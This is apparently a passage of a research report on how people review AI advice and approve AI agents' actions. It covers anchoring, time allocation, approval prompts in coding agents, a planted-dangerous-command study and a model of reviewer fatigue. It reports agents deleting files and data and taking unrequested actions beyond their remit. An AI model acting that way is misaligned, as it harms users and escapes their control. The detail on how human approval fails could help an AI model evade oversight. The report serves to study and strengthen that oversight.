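Strickland and colleagues' 2026 guide also reanalyses an experiment in which people detected conflicts with and without an aid. In some blocks, they also had to press a different key whenever an aircraft had a particular call sign, a task the aid did not help with. Excitation from the aid's advice could be harmful here, because people might respond to the conflict before noticing the call sign.

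Participants seem to have adjusted for this. Excitation was weak throughout, and weaker still when they had to remember call signs. Evidence of inhibition was strong in those blocks but mixed when there were no call signs to remember, as one statistical test favoured inhibition and another was almost neutral.

Thresholds were lower with the aid than without it, unlike in the 2021 experiment. People again raised their thresholds to allow time for the second task, but raised them less when they had the aid. If the same happens at the hospital, an agent that makes routine approvals easier could leave the manager less time to notice a problem that isn't in any of the proposals.

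### Do people become more cautious with AI?

Findings about thresholds are different in studies that compare kinds of advice. In *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support*, van Maanen, Bachmann and colleagues (2025) asked members of the public to look for broken bones in X-rays and to agree or disagree with advice. They labeled the advice as coming from either an AI or people (other participants in the first experiment, trained radiologists in the second). Each experiment had 46 participants, and the advice was right only about 60 to 67 percent of the time.

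People responded more slowly to advice labelled as AI, by 90 milliseconds in the first experiment and 47 in the second. The researchers attribute this to higher thresholds, since the evidence rates hardly differed. The effect is small, and the evidence for it was weaker in the second experiment. In the first experiment, a coding error made the AI advice slightly less accurate than the human advice. Participants had been told they were helping to validate an image-recognition system, which may have encouraged them to scrutinise the AI.

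van Maanen and colleagues also report a preference for agreeing with advice from either source, 5 to 30 times as large as the effect of the AI label. This looks like support for the head-start route, but the model makes it hard to interpret. In both experiments, the best-fitting version let thresholds depend on whether the advice matched the X-ray, which nobody can know before examining the image. Strickland's team had ruled out a similar dependence in the 2021 model because it would be circular. In the second experiment, the supposed preference for agreeing even reversed when the advice was right.

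In *Probabilistic risk uncertainty assessment for driver over-trust and under-trust* (2026), Ding, Hu and colleagues fitted the diffusion model to 7,200 decisions about a simulated self-driving car. Thirty people watched videos of the car approaching an obstacle in five traffic situations. They had six seconds to say whether they trusted it to complete the manoeuvre, and then saw whether it did. The car succeeded 90, 70 or 50 percent of the time, depending on the block. Trusting it won 10 points if it succeeded and lost 10 if it failed, while distrusting it won 5 if it failed and nothing if it succeeded.

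Participants decided faster when the car was more reliable. According to the model, this was not because they had lowered their standard of evidence. Evidence for trusting a more reliable car built up faster, and participants needed more of it before deciding about the most reliable one, with thresholds of 2.9 to 3.5 for the 90 percent car compared with 2.0 to 2.2 for the others.

But the evidence in this task was mostly about how the car performed in general. Ding and colleagues assume that a person's decision to trust the car is unrelated to whether it then fails. In one of the harder scenarios, the model predicts that people trust the 70 percent car 79 percent of the time, so they trust a car that then fails in 0.79 × 0.30, or 24 percent, of trials. If the assumption holds, a higher threshold would not have helped them recognise a particular failure. Similarly, a manager who spends longer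 studying an agent's track record, without opening the file, would be no better at recognising a particular mistake.

In *A race to belief*, Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas (2025) gave 102 Colombian students 30 imagined situations and asked whether they would rather consult an AI or a person. The students started out nearly neutral, then accumulated evidence towards the AI for factual questions and towards the person for social ones. Their thresholds, meaning how much evidence they needed before choosing, played little part in whom they chose. Since the students never received advice, the study can't show how carefully they would have checked it.

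| Study | Comparison | Result for thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Strickland and colleagues (2021) | Aid or no aid | Almost unchanged |
| Strickland and colleagues (2026), reanalysis | Aid or no aid, some blocks with a second task | Lower with the aid |
| van Maanen and colleagues | AI or human label | Slightly higher for AI |
| Ding and colleagues | More or less reliable car | Higher for the 90 percent car |
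| Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas | Factual or social questions | Little part in the preference |

The studies disagree about thresholds partly because they compare different things. Someone can be more careful with an AI's advice than with a radiologist's and still be less careful than with no advice. Only the two air traffic experiments in the table include decisions without advice, and neither found that the aid made people more cautious.

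### What response times can reveal about checking

In the 2021 experiment, accuracy fell by 16 points when the advice was wrong, and the right answers participants still gave took 23 percent longer than matched right answers given without advice. A supervisor who took long reviews as a sign of care would have been most reassured where participants made the most mistakes. According to the fitted model, participants slowed down because the advice made the right answer harder to reach, not because they required more evidence. The X-ray participants also slowed down, but apparently because they did require more evidence. Response times alone would show the delay in both cases but not its cause.

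People can also take similar amounts of time to reach decisions in very different ways. In the driving scenario with the 24 percent figure, Ding's estimates imply an average decision time of 1.00 seconds for the 70 percent car and 0.94 seconds for the 90 percent car. But the evidence rate was more than twice as high for the 90 percent car, and the threshold was a third higher.

Longer response times therefore do not necessarily mean more independent checking. This is an inference for reviews that last minutes, because nobody in the air traffic experiment had more than eight seconds. The experiment measured delays and errors, but the conclusion that thresholds stayed the same depends on the model. A manager who spends six extra minutes opening files has had the chance to check more, but the experiments give reason to doubt that the extra time alone shows that she did.

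When a workplace has too few decisions to fit a model, Strickland's team suggest looking for the signs of inhibition: right advice makes people more accurate, and wrong advice makes them less accurate and slower. An organisation can look for these signs only if it knows which advice was wrong, for example from auditing a sample of past decisions.

It can also record what reviewers examine. *(Some) Benefits in Operator Decisions to Use AI After Experiencing Optimal Outcomes* (Patton, Clegg and colleagues, 2025) measured how much evidence people collected about ships' movements while using a machine-learning aid. Training required participants to collect a lot of evidence and use the aid often. Once they could choose, they did less of both but still performed better than on unaided trials. The amount of evidence alone therefore doesn't show how good a review was either. For the hospital's scans,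 it would help to know which files the manager opened and whether she usually catches faulty lists, in addition to knowing that she spent six minutes on this one.

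## Does more time improve decisions made with AI advice?

Everyone in the air traffic experiments had the same eight seconds, so those experiments can't show whether extra time would have helped people reject wrong advice. *Deciding Fast and Slow* (Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) varied the time. It also derived a rule for dividing limited time among AI-assisted decisions and tested it on several hundred people.

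### Anchoring on the AI's answer

People who see an answer before working out their own tend to end up too close to it, which psychologists call anchoring. Tversky and Kahneman's classic explanation, proposed in 1974, is that a person starts from the answer she has seen, adjusts it using what she knows, and stops as soon as she reaches something plausible. Later researchers argued that stopping early is a sensible way to save time. If so, people with more time should move further from a wrong answer.

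Rastogi and colleagues describe anchoring as giving the AI's advice too much weight in a calculation of odds. The person multiplies together the odds from each source of information, after raising each to an exponent that sets how heavily that source counts. An exponent of 1 is the correct weight. Suppose a student's file favours "fail" by 4 to 1, but an AI that is right 70 percent of the time predicts "pass". The advice favours "pass" by 0.7/0.3, or 2.3 to 1, so the two together still favour "fail" by 1.7 to 1. If the person anchors on the advice with an exponent of 2, it counts for 5.4 to 1 and outweighs the file.

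Misplaced trust can cause the same mistake. Someone who believes the AI is right 85 percent of the time will weigh its advice at odds of 5.7 to 1 and also answer "pass", even without anchoring. So the fact that people follow wrong advice doesn't prove that they anchored on it. The distinction matters because no one can learn how reliable the AI is by spending more time with the file.

### Ten seconds or twenty-five

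In the first experiment, 47 people recruited online predicted whether students would pass or fail a course. For each student they saw ten facts, such as past failures, absences and the parents' jobs, together with the AI's prediction. After 15 practice cases, they judged 36 more in four blocks, with 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds per case depending on the block. Nobody could move on before the time was up.

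The researchers planted eight errors by reversing the AI's prediction in eight medium-difficulty cases it had got right. Participants rejected this wrong advice 48 percent of the time when they had 10 seconds and 67 percent of the time when they had 25. A line fitted to all four times rises by about one percentage point per second, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.1 to 1.8 points. The benefit is probably real, but its size is uncertain because each person saw only two planted errors at each time.

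The researchers had also told participants that the AI was 85 percent accurate, but with the planted errors included, it was right in only 58 percent of the test cases. Participants may therefore have accepted some of the wrong advice because they trusted the 85 percent figure.

The planted errors were probably easier to catch than the AI's own. The AI's overall accuracy implies that it was also wrong in seven of the other 28 cases, but participants disagreed with its advice in only about 10 percent of those 28, however long they had. Rastogi and colleagues infer that participants knew no more than the AI about these cases. Extra time helped people notice that a prediction contradicted the file, but there is no sign that it helped them catch the AI's own mistakes.

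### A rule for dividing the time

The allocation rule sorts cases into high and low confidence by the AI's own estimate of how likely each prediction is to be right. It gives every high-confidence case the shortest time allowed and divides the remaining time equally among the low-confidence cases. Suppose the hospital manager has an hour for thirty proposals, the minimum is one minute each, and the AI has low confidence in its predictions for six. The other 24 proposals take 24 minutes, which leaves 36 minutes, or six for each low-confidence proposal.

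Rastogi and colleagues proved that this division gives the highest accuracy, assuming that more time never makes the person and the AI together less accurate on low-confidence cases or more accurate on high-confidence ones. The result follows almost immediately from that assumption, because moving time from a confident prediction to an uncertain one then cannot reduce accuracy.

The assumption is plausible if extra time makes people reject correct advice as well as wrong advice. Suppose 15 more seconds make people reject wrong advice 19 points more often, as in the first experiment, and correct advice 5 points more often (an invented figure). The extra time then improves accuracy if the AI is right less than 79 percent of the time, and reduces it if the AI is right more often. But if reviewers can use the extra time to catch high-confidence mistakes without rejecting more correct advice,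 the assumption fails, and high-confidence cases may deserve more time too.

The rule also ignores differences in the cost of errors. Suppose the agent has a 2 percent chance of being wrong about the $40,000 payment and a 40 percent chance of being wrong about a meeting where a mistake would cost $50. The expected loss from accepting its advice is $800 for the payment and $20 for the meeting, yet a manager following the rule would give the meeting the long review and the payment the short one. A low confidence score can show where errors are likely, but the manager still has to consider their cost.

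### Testing the rule

For the second experiment, the researchers made sure that people knew something the AI didn't. They trained a new AI on seven of the ten facts, leaving out the students' hours of study, their evenings out with friends and any extra educational support. The 479 participants saw all ten. Of the 40 test cases, 20 were high-confidence, meaning that the AI put the probability of its prediction at 75 percent or more. The researchers divided participants into five groups:

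| Group | Seconds per case | Overall accuracy | Accuracy when low-confidence advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI advice | 25 | 61.9% | 61.8% |
| Advice, equal times | 17.5 | 61.5% | 36.4% |
| Advice, random times | 10 or 25 | 61.1% | 36.2% |
| Advice, time set by AI confidence | 25 if low, 10 if high | 61.0% | 37.5% |
| The same, with the AI's confidence shown | 25 if low, 10 if high | 61.9% | 43.8% |

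The AI alone was right 60 percent of the time. No way of allocating time made people with advice more accurate overall than people without it.

Adjusting time alone barely helped, even where the rule gave people the most time. When low-confidence advice was wrong, people with 25 seconds were right 37.5 percent of the time, compared with 36.4 percent for those with 17.5 seconds. The trend in the first experiment predicts a gain of about 7.5 points. The most likely reason for the difference is that the wrong advice here came from the AI's own mistakes, not from reversed predictions. People without advice also had 25 seconds per case and were right 61.8 percent of the time, so wrong advice lowered accuracy by about 24 points even with the extra time.

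Under the rule, people had 10 seconds for high-confidence cases and should have accepted most of the advice, but they agreed with it only 84 percent of the time, compared with 88 percent in the groups with equal or random times. Rastogi and colleagues suggest that these people had come to distrust the AI. It may have seemed worse than it was because long reviews always came with its least confident predictions. The AI was also overconfident, since it was right in only 70 percent of the cases where its confidence was 75 percent or higher.

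Showing people the AI's confidence worked better. When low-confidence advice was wrong, these people agreed with it significantly less often than the other groups that received advice. But only ten of the 40 cases were of this kind, so a six-point gain on them could raise overall accuracy by at most about 1.6 points. The actual difference in overall accuracy was smaller and not statistically significant.

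The experiment can't show whether the timing contributed to this gain, because no group saw the AI's confidence while having the same time for every case. The gain may have come entirely from the words "low confidence".

The AI was right on only half of the 20 low-confidence cases, no better than chance. Hiding its advice might have been better than giving people longer to consider it. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2024) reports that Noti and Chen tried something similar with predictions of reoffending, and that accuracy rose when people saw advice only in cases where the AI was more likely than they were to be right.

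### Making people think first

People can't anchor on advice they haven't seen, so several researchers have asked people to work on the case first. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested "cognitive forcing functions", system features that make people think analytically. One asks for a first answer before showing the AI's recommendation, and another shows the recommendation only on request. These features reduced overreliance compared with showing an explanation alongside the advice. However, people tended to like and trust a system less the better they performed with it. The features also mostly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking, and an employer can't assume that all reviewers do.

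Swaroop and colleagues tested whether this approach still works when people are in a hurry. In each puzzle, participants chose a medicine for a sick alien by applying a set of rules to its symptoms. The AI recommended the best medicine 60 percent of the time, an acceptable but inferior one, worth half a point, 20 percent of the time, and a wrong one 20 percent of the time. In the main experiment, 316 people worked for 20 minutes, some with a clock showing a recommended limit of 60 seconds per puzzle. Overreliance here is the share of wrong or inferior recommendations that people accepted.

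| | No time pressure: score, seconds, overreliance | Time pressure: score, seconds, overreliance |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 66%, 86, – | 51%, 44, – |
| Advice shown with the puzzle | 77%, 76, 41% | 74%, 41, 59% |
| Advice shown after a first answer | 79%, 79, 36% | 76%, 55, 44% |

Without the clock, the two ways of giving advice did not differ significantly. With it, immediate advice saved 14 seconds per puzzle and increased overreliance, but scores remained similar because the AI's advice was usually right. Asking for an answer first may have raised scores by two percentage points, though we can't confirm this from the data. If it did, each additional correct answer took 14/0.02 = 700 extra seconds, or nearly 12 minutes. That would be worthwhile for the hospital's scans but not for the gloves.

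Answering before seeing the AI's advice helped some people much more than others. In an exploratory analysis, Swaroop and colleagues split participants into those who overrelied on the AI more and those who overrelied less. Under time pressure, the group that overrelied more got 55 percent of hard puzzles right with immediate advice and 70 percent when they answered first. The other group was about equally accurate either way, and faster with immediate advice. Overreliance in the first half of the session predicted overreliance in the second, so a system could learn which reviewers should answer before seeing advice.

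People can also keep hurrying after a deadline is removed. In an earlier experiment, 159 people alternated between five-minute shifts with and without time pressure. Once they had worked under time pressure, they kept up much the same pace in later shifts without it. A manager who rushes through 28 routine proposals may therefore not slow down for the payment, even if its time limit is longer.

Answering before seeing the AI's advice doesn't protect people from mistakes they share with the AI. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) asked 86 people whether pairs of photographs showed the same man. The AI was right 92.5 percent of the time. In one condition, its advice appeared with the photographs. In another, people answered first and saw the advice only if it contradicted their answer, which they could then change.

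| Share of all decisions | Advice shown with photographs | Advice shown only after disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected right advice | 5.6% | 4.0% |
| Accepted wrong advice | 2.1% | 0.9% |
| Made the AI's mistake without seeing its advice | – | 1.9% |
| Total errors | 7.7% | 6.8% |

The difference in total errors was not significant. People who answered before seeing the AI's advice accepted wrong advice less often, but when they had already made the same mistake as the AI, nothing prompted them to look again. As a result, they agreed with the AI's mistakes more often overall (2.8 percent of decisions compared with 2.1 percent).

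Letting people ask for advice, rather than showing it automatically, did not improve overall accuracy either. In another experiment by Kokje and colleagues, 80 people could choose when to see the AI's verdict and did so for about 27 percent of the photographs. They did better than with automatic advice when they asked and the advice was right, but worse when the advice was right and they hadn't asked.

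### Waiting for a slow algorithm

A system can also give people time to think by delaying its advice. In *A Slow Algorithm Improves Users' Assessments of the Algorithm's Accuracy*, Park, Barber and colleagues (2019) found that a slower response can help people judge how accurate an algorithm is. They suggest that a wait may be worthwhile for important decisions, such as whether to consider someone for parole. The wait adds deliberation time only if people use it to study the case, so it works best if the case is already on the screen.

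But people may also take slowness as a sign of poor quality. *Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic but not human* (2020) reports that people take visible effort as a sign of a good prediction when it comes from a person, because they think prediction is hard for humans, but not when it comes from an algorithm, because they think prediction is easy for algorithms. A delay might therefore make people sceptical of good advice as well as bad. Asking the reviewer for her own answer before showing her the AI's gives her time to think without making the AI look slow.

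### When more time increases reliance

Extra time reduced agreement with the AI in Rastogi's first experiment, but *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration* (Cao, Gomez and Huang, 2023) found that people were more likely to follow the AI when they had more time to reconsider their first answer after seeing its suggestion. Participants solved spatial problems and estimated quantities. The researchers separately varied the time participants had before giving a first answer, and its effect depended on the task.

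The two results are compatible if people start from whichever answer comes first and need time to move away from it. Suppose the hospital manager, given as much time as she wanted, would put the chance that the list of scans is sound at 60 percent. She might start at 95 percent if she sees the agent's assurance first, or at 20 percent if she looks through the files first. If she is hurried and moves only halfway to 60 percent, she ends at 77.5 percent in the first case and 40 percent in the second. With more time she gets closer to 60 percent, so she relies on the agent less in the first case and more in the second.

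In Rastogi's experiment people saw the AI's answer from the start, while in Cao's they answered first and had to move away from their own answer to follow the AI's. This difference may explain the results, but that is an inference from separate experiments with different tasks. It also doesn't fully account for Swaroop's experiment, where participants tended to overrely more under time pressure even when they had answered first, though the effect was marginal. The time pressure also gave them less time for their first answer, so they may have had less confidence in it and given it up more easily.

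More reliance on the AI is good only when the AI's answer is better than the reviewer's. A longer second period helps a reviewer who needs time to accept that she was wrong as much as one who needs time to see that the AI was wrong. How often people agree with the AI is therefore not enough to show whether the extra time improved their decisions.

### Experts in a hurry

Most of these participants were members of the public doing unfamiliar tasks. Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024), in *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, studied 28 pathology professionals, more than half of whom had over 15 years' experience. The professionals estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with a real AI model's estimate. For half of the images they had a ten-second countdown, and the image blurred after 7.5 seconds.

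On average, the experts moved 49 percent of the way from their earlier estimate to the AI's when they had unlimited time, and 55 percent when they had the countdown. An expert who had estimated 30 percent and saw an AI estimate of 50 percent would end at about 40 percent with unlimited time and 41 percent with the countdown. The difference is statistically significant but small, and it fits the idea that people with less time stay closer to the AI's answer when they see it at the start.

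Rosbach and colleagues also looked for confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. The experts gave wrong AI estimates more weight when these were close to their own earlier mistakes. The researchers had expected time pressure to strengthen this bias, but concluded that it seemed to weaken it, because the gap between the expert's final estimate and the AI's was 56% of the original gap under time pressure, compared with 65% without it.

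This fall doesn't show that the bias weakened, because giving more weight to all advice would produce the same result. An expert who moves a fraction w of the way towards every AI estimate always leaves 1 − w of the original gap. The researchers compared the weights given to agreeing and conflicting advice, but not separately for hurried and unhurried decisions.

Two studies suggest that time pressure makes wrong advice harder to catch. Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025) summarise both in *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*. Rieger and Manzey (2022) gave people 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect X-rays of luggage. People performed worse under the shorter limit, with or without an automated aid, and they accepted many of the aid's wrong recommendations. In Tatasciore and Loft (2024), people accepted or rejected automated advice about which uncrewed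 vehicle to send on a mission, and they detected fewer of its errors when they had 12 seconds instead of 25.

Salatino and colleagues gave 36 military cadets and officers 4 or 15 seconds to decide whether a simulated drone should attack. In some blocks of trials, an AI made a recommendation after they had read the scenario. Participants attacked in 96 percent of cases where an attack was clearly justified, 2 percent where it clearly wasn't, and 60 percent of moral dilemmas. The researchers report no effect of time pressure or AI advice on these choices.

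However, participants felt less responsible when they had less time and when they received AI advice. On a scale from −100 to 100, their average rating was 71 with 4 seconds and 73 with 15 seconds, and 69 with AI advice and 75 without it. The researchers link the effect of time pressure to overreliance, but that explanation is speculative because they did not report how often participants accepted wrong recommendations.

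### Financial pressure

Financial incentives can lead people to take longer without making them more accurate. In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Haduong and Smith (2024) asked 302 people whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Participants gave a first verdict, saw the AI's, and then gave a final one. In the basic condition, they earned 50 cents for each correct answer. In a second condition, they also lost 80 cents for each wrong answer, and in a third, they earned the 50 cents only if they answered correctly within 30 seconds.

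The threat of losing money made people spend 40 percent longer on their first verdict and 10 percent longer considering the advice, but their accuracy hardly changed. Neither the reviews nor the advice contained much usable evidence. People can identify fake reviews of this kind only about 55 percent of the time, and the researchers had chosen reviews on which the AI was right exactly half the time. In the diffusion model, extra time helps very little when evidence is that weak.

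The 30-second limit slightly reduced accuracy. People took about 30 seconds per review in the basic condition, so the limit should hardly have affected them, but they hurried and finished in 20 seconds on average. One participant admitted to going with the AI's decision when timed. A time limit can therefore cut deliberation time by more than intended.

Haduong and Smith also gave some participants a written explanation of the AI's verdict. ChatGPT wrote these explanations and could have argued for either answer, but participants who saw them were still more accurate than those who saw none. Without added pressure, they were better at both correcting their own mistakes and resisting the AI's. Time pressure removed both advantages. If a current AI system explains its advice, reviewers may need time to judge the explanation before they can benefit from it.

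### From simple classifiers to current AI

The AI in Rastogi's study was a small statistical model that gave a one-word prediction and was wrong in 40 percent of the test cases. Current AI systems make far fewer mistakes on many tasks, explain their answers and respond to follow-up questions. Anchoring is a human tendency, so people probably still anchor on these systems' answers, but the study's percentages are much less likely to apply.

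If every decision gets extra time, the time spent per mistake caught rises as the AI's mistakes become rarer. In Rastogi's first experiment, 15 extra seconds raised the rejection of planted errors by 19 percentage points, and 22 percent of the cases contained such errors. Each additional error caught therefore took 15/(0.19 × 0.22) seconds, or about six minutes, of extra time. If only one case in a hundred contained an error and people caught them equally well, it would take more than two hours. Spending that long may be reasonable for $40,000 payments but not for glove orders. A better AI makes it more important to concentrate time on decisions whose errors are expensive.

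When an AI is more accurate, people can also find fewer errors by rereading the same material. The manager may still know things that the agent doesn't, or be able to find them out. Spending six minutes calling the supplier on a known number could reveal that the bank account is false, while rereading the agent's summary for that long might only make the payment seem more familiar.

To form her own view, she should look at the evidence before she sees the agent's recommendation. This is easy when an AI offers a diagnosis, but harder with an approval prompt, because the proposed action is itself the recommendation. The hospital's software could show her the supplier's payment history and ask whether anything looks wrong before it reveals the proposed payment. A colleague could also check the account details without knowing the agent's conclusion.

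The software should also tell her why it is giving her more time. If she sees "This account is new", she knows what to check, while an unexplained eight-minute timer might only make her distrust the agent. The evidence for giving reasons comes mainly from one group in Rastogi's second experiment. When low-confidence advice was wrong, that group's accuracy was still 18 points below that of people who saw no advice.

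None of these experiments gave people more time for decisions where errors were more serious. Rastogi's rule set the time according to the AI's confidence, and the other studies changed the time, the payment or the order of the advice regardless of each case's stakes. The case for allocating time by stakes therefore rests on theory. The experiments also indicate that the time has to give the reviewer a real chance to learn something, which a compulsory wait in front of the AI's answer often doesn't.

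## How carefully do people review the actions of AI agents?

An approval prompt usually reaches a reviewer in the middle of other work. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, was built to ask the user's permission before running a command or changing a file. The next request may follow within seconds. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues quote a practitioner who thought these requests defeated the point of using an agent, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

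Approval prompts look much the same whatever is at stake. Each one shows a single action with the same buttons, and it usually gives the command but not its effects. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a command that clears out old build files and recompiles a program. In one project it removes only files that the computer can regenerate, but in another the build instructions make it delete the source code and its history. A reviewer who sees only the command has no reason to spend more time on the second project.

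When AI agents misuse files, the consequences vary widely. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collected 290 public reports of such misuse. Among the cases where it was possible to tell whether the user recovered, recovery was easy in 31 percent and took substantial effort in 29 percent. In the other 40 percent, some or all of the data was permanently lost.

### What users approve

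Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of permission prompts. Most prompts are routine, so this high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. If 97 percent of the actions were safe, a perfectly careful reviewer would approve 97 percent too.

The same users reject 39 percent of plans, which describe what the agent intends to do. They are evidently willing to disagree with an agent. But a person may reject a plan just because she prefers another approach, so the gap between 39 and 3 percent doesn't show how many dangerous commands users approve.

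Approving without reading can be the best policy for low-stakes actions. Someone who has learned that 97 percent of prompts are safe starts with log odds of 3.5 in favour of approval. In the earlier example, that is above the threshold for an error cost of 100 but far below the 7.59 needed for an error cost of 10,000. The habit is dangerous because she often can't tell from the prompt which kind of decision she is making.

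Many users also turn off approval prompts. According to Anthropic, 62 percent have at some point bypassed permission checks or set Claude Code to run shell commands without approval, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks bypassed.

### A planted dangerous command

To find out what reviewers miss, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no harm, because only the displayed text had changed. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 percent) refused. Anthropic's automatic check, called auto mode, blocked 937 of the same commands (89 percent).

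| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught six of the 116 commands that the check missed, so using both would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6 percent, which is hardly better than the check alone. A person who sees only a few doubtful cases might review them more carefully than one who has to approve everything, but this study didn't test that.

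Testers refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. The check's rate stayed flat, so the later commands were apparently no harder to recognise. However, each tester saw only one planted command, so the two rates come from different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have been the fastest clickers from the start. Since testers missed about five in six even early on, fatigue can explain only part of the problem.

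The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose by approving. A developer whose own database was at risk might have taken more care. However, the testers knew that they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful than they would otherwise have been.

Anthropic was also studying its own product, and the result supports a change that lets its agent work longer without interruption. The comparison leaves out false alarms, so a check that blocked every command would have scored 100 percent. An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, is somewhat reassuring on this point. It reports that in 10,000 real actions from employees' sessions, the version of the check then in use blocked only 0.4 percent of harmless actions.

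### Simulations with more to catch

People reviewed agents' actions much better in two smaller experiments. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an assistant through a simulated day. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions, such as reading bank transactions, went beyond what the user had asked for. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them unsafe, and compared four ways of presenting the requests.

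| Study and prompt | Time per prompt (seconds) | Unsafe or unrequested actions stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Not reported | 13.6% |
| Yan, approval of every action | 8 (mean) | 60% |
| Hossain and colleagues, short description | 16 (median) | 45% |
| The same, with exact details of the action | 23 | 57% |
| The same, with the user's instructions and a full log | 39 | 68% |
| The same facts, arranged around the action's consequence | 33 | 76% |

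The most likely reason for the gap is how often something was wrong. Reviewers who find a problem in every second or third request expect to find more, while Anthropic's testers had one bad command to find in a session that could run past 50 prompts, which is closer to real use. Session length can't be the main reason, because Anthropic's testers did far worse than these participants from the beginning.

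In an experiment by Hossain and colleagues, people whose prompts contained more information took longer and approved fewer unsafe requests, though the experiment can't separate the effect of the time from that of the information. When the prompt arranged the same facts around the consequence, people decided about five seconds faster than with the log and approved eight percentage points fewer unsafe requests. A higher evidence rate would produce this pattern, but after adjustment, the difference in unsafe approvals could be anywhere from 20 points fewer to 4 points more. People who saw the consequence also refused 14 percent of legitimate requests, compared with 8 percent for those who saw only a short description.

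Showing people fewer prompts did not by itself improve their decisions. For another group in Yan's experiment, an automatic check allowed eight harmless actions and sent the other ten to the person for review, including all seven unrequested actions. People in this group spent about 12 seconds on each prompt instead of 8, but they blocked 54 percent of the unrequested actions, compared with 60 percent among people who reviewed every action. The whole task took them only about two minutes, so fewer prompts could do little to reduce fatigue.

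People in the first group also did not always distinguish between kinds of consequence. Twelve of the 34 allowed the assistant to permanently delete an old timesheet, and twelve allowed it to buy $12 of travel insurance.

### What happens at work

Of the 107 practitioners who answered Salerno and colleagues' questions about permissions, 77 percent said they check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully than other requests. About 48 percent said they read requests carefully, 34 percent said they skim them, and 21 percent said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time.

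People who carefully review an agent's code don't always review its actions as carefully. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61 percent often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67 percent of the others. The difference was not statistically significant.

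Developers who knew about the dangers weren't more careful either. Of those who knew of a security or privacy incident or a concerning practice involving agents, 70 percent often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43 percent of those who knew of none. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear about more incidents and approve more actions. Developers of safety-critical systems also reported more approvals without close review than other developers, for six of the seven types of action.

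These are people's own accounts. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) instead examined records of 11,429 reviews of code changes proposed by AI agents, made by 400 repeat reviewers. As reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and their comments on specific lines fell by 22 percent, while the time until they finished a review increased about 3.5-fold. Approval rates for changes written by people fell over the same period, and the agents' changes did not get smaller.

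The study's interpretation is that changes waited longer in the queue while reviewers spent less time inspecting them. In this report's terms, decision latency rose and deliberation time fell. But comments measure deliberation only indirectly, and reviewing a code change differs from answering a prompt.

Anthropic did not report how long users look at real prompts. If they take 8 seconds per prompt, as in Yan's simulation, and one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, then people who catch 13.6 percent of dangerous prompts spend about 16 hours answering prompts for each dangerous one they stop.

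### Serious harm in real sessions

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged. An AI model graded how serious any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3 percent of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of flagged sessions in auto mode. Harm counted as serious if it was at least as severe as deleting rows from a production database.

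These are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, so auto mode could have the lower share and still do more harm overall. Suppose the safety system flags 1 percent of manual sessions and 3 percent of auto mode sessions, perhaps because auto mode sessions run longer. Out of 100,000 sessions of each kind, 63 manual sessions and 72 auto mode sessions would then contain serious harm. Auto mode would do more harm overall only if the system flagged its sessions more than 2.6 times as often as manual ones, and Anthropic doesn't give the rates.

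Users also chose which mode to work in. If they kept manual approval for their riskiest work, manual sessions would contain more harm for that reason alone. The comparison therefore doesn't measure how much harm auto mode prevents, but it does show that serious harm gets past manual approval in real use and that it was less common among the flagged auto mode sessions.

### When asking more often lets more danger through

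Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models a reviewer who tires. An automatic guard gives each action a risk score. Actions below a cut-off run immediately, and the guard escalates the rest to a person. The probability that she recognises a dangerous action on review number n is

r(n) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 · max(0, n − C)),

where C is her capacity. She makes no mistakes in her first C reviews. After that, each review costs her two percentage points of reliability, until she catches only one dangerous action in five. With a capacity of 25, she catches 60 percent at the 45th review and 20 percent from the 65th onwards.

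Lowering the cut-off sends the reviewer more actions, so fewer dangerous ones get past the guard. But every review, even of a harmless action, tires her and makes her less reliable on the next one. Turan ran the model on 125 actions of the kind coding agents take, two thirds of them labelled dangerous.

| Capacity C | Best share to escalate | Danger let through at the best share | Danger let through if everything is escalated |
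|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

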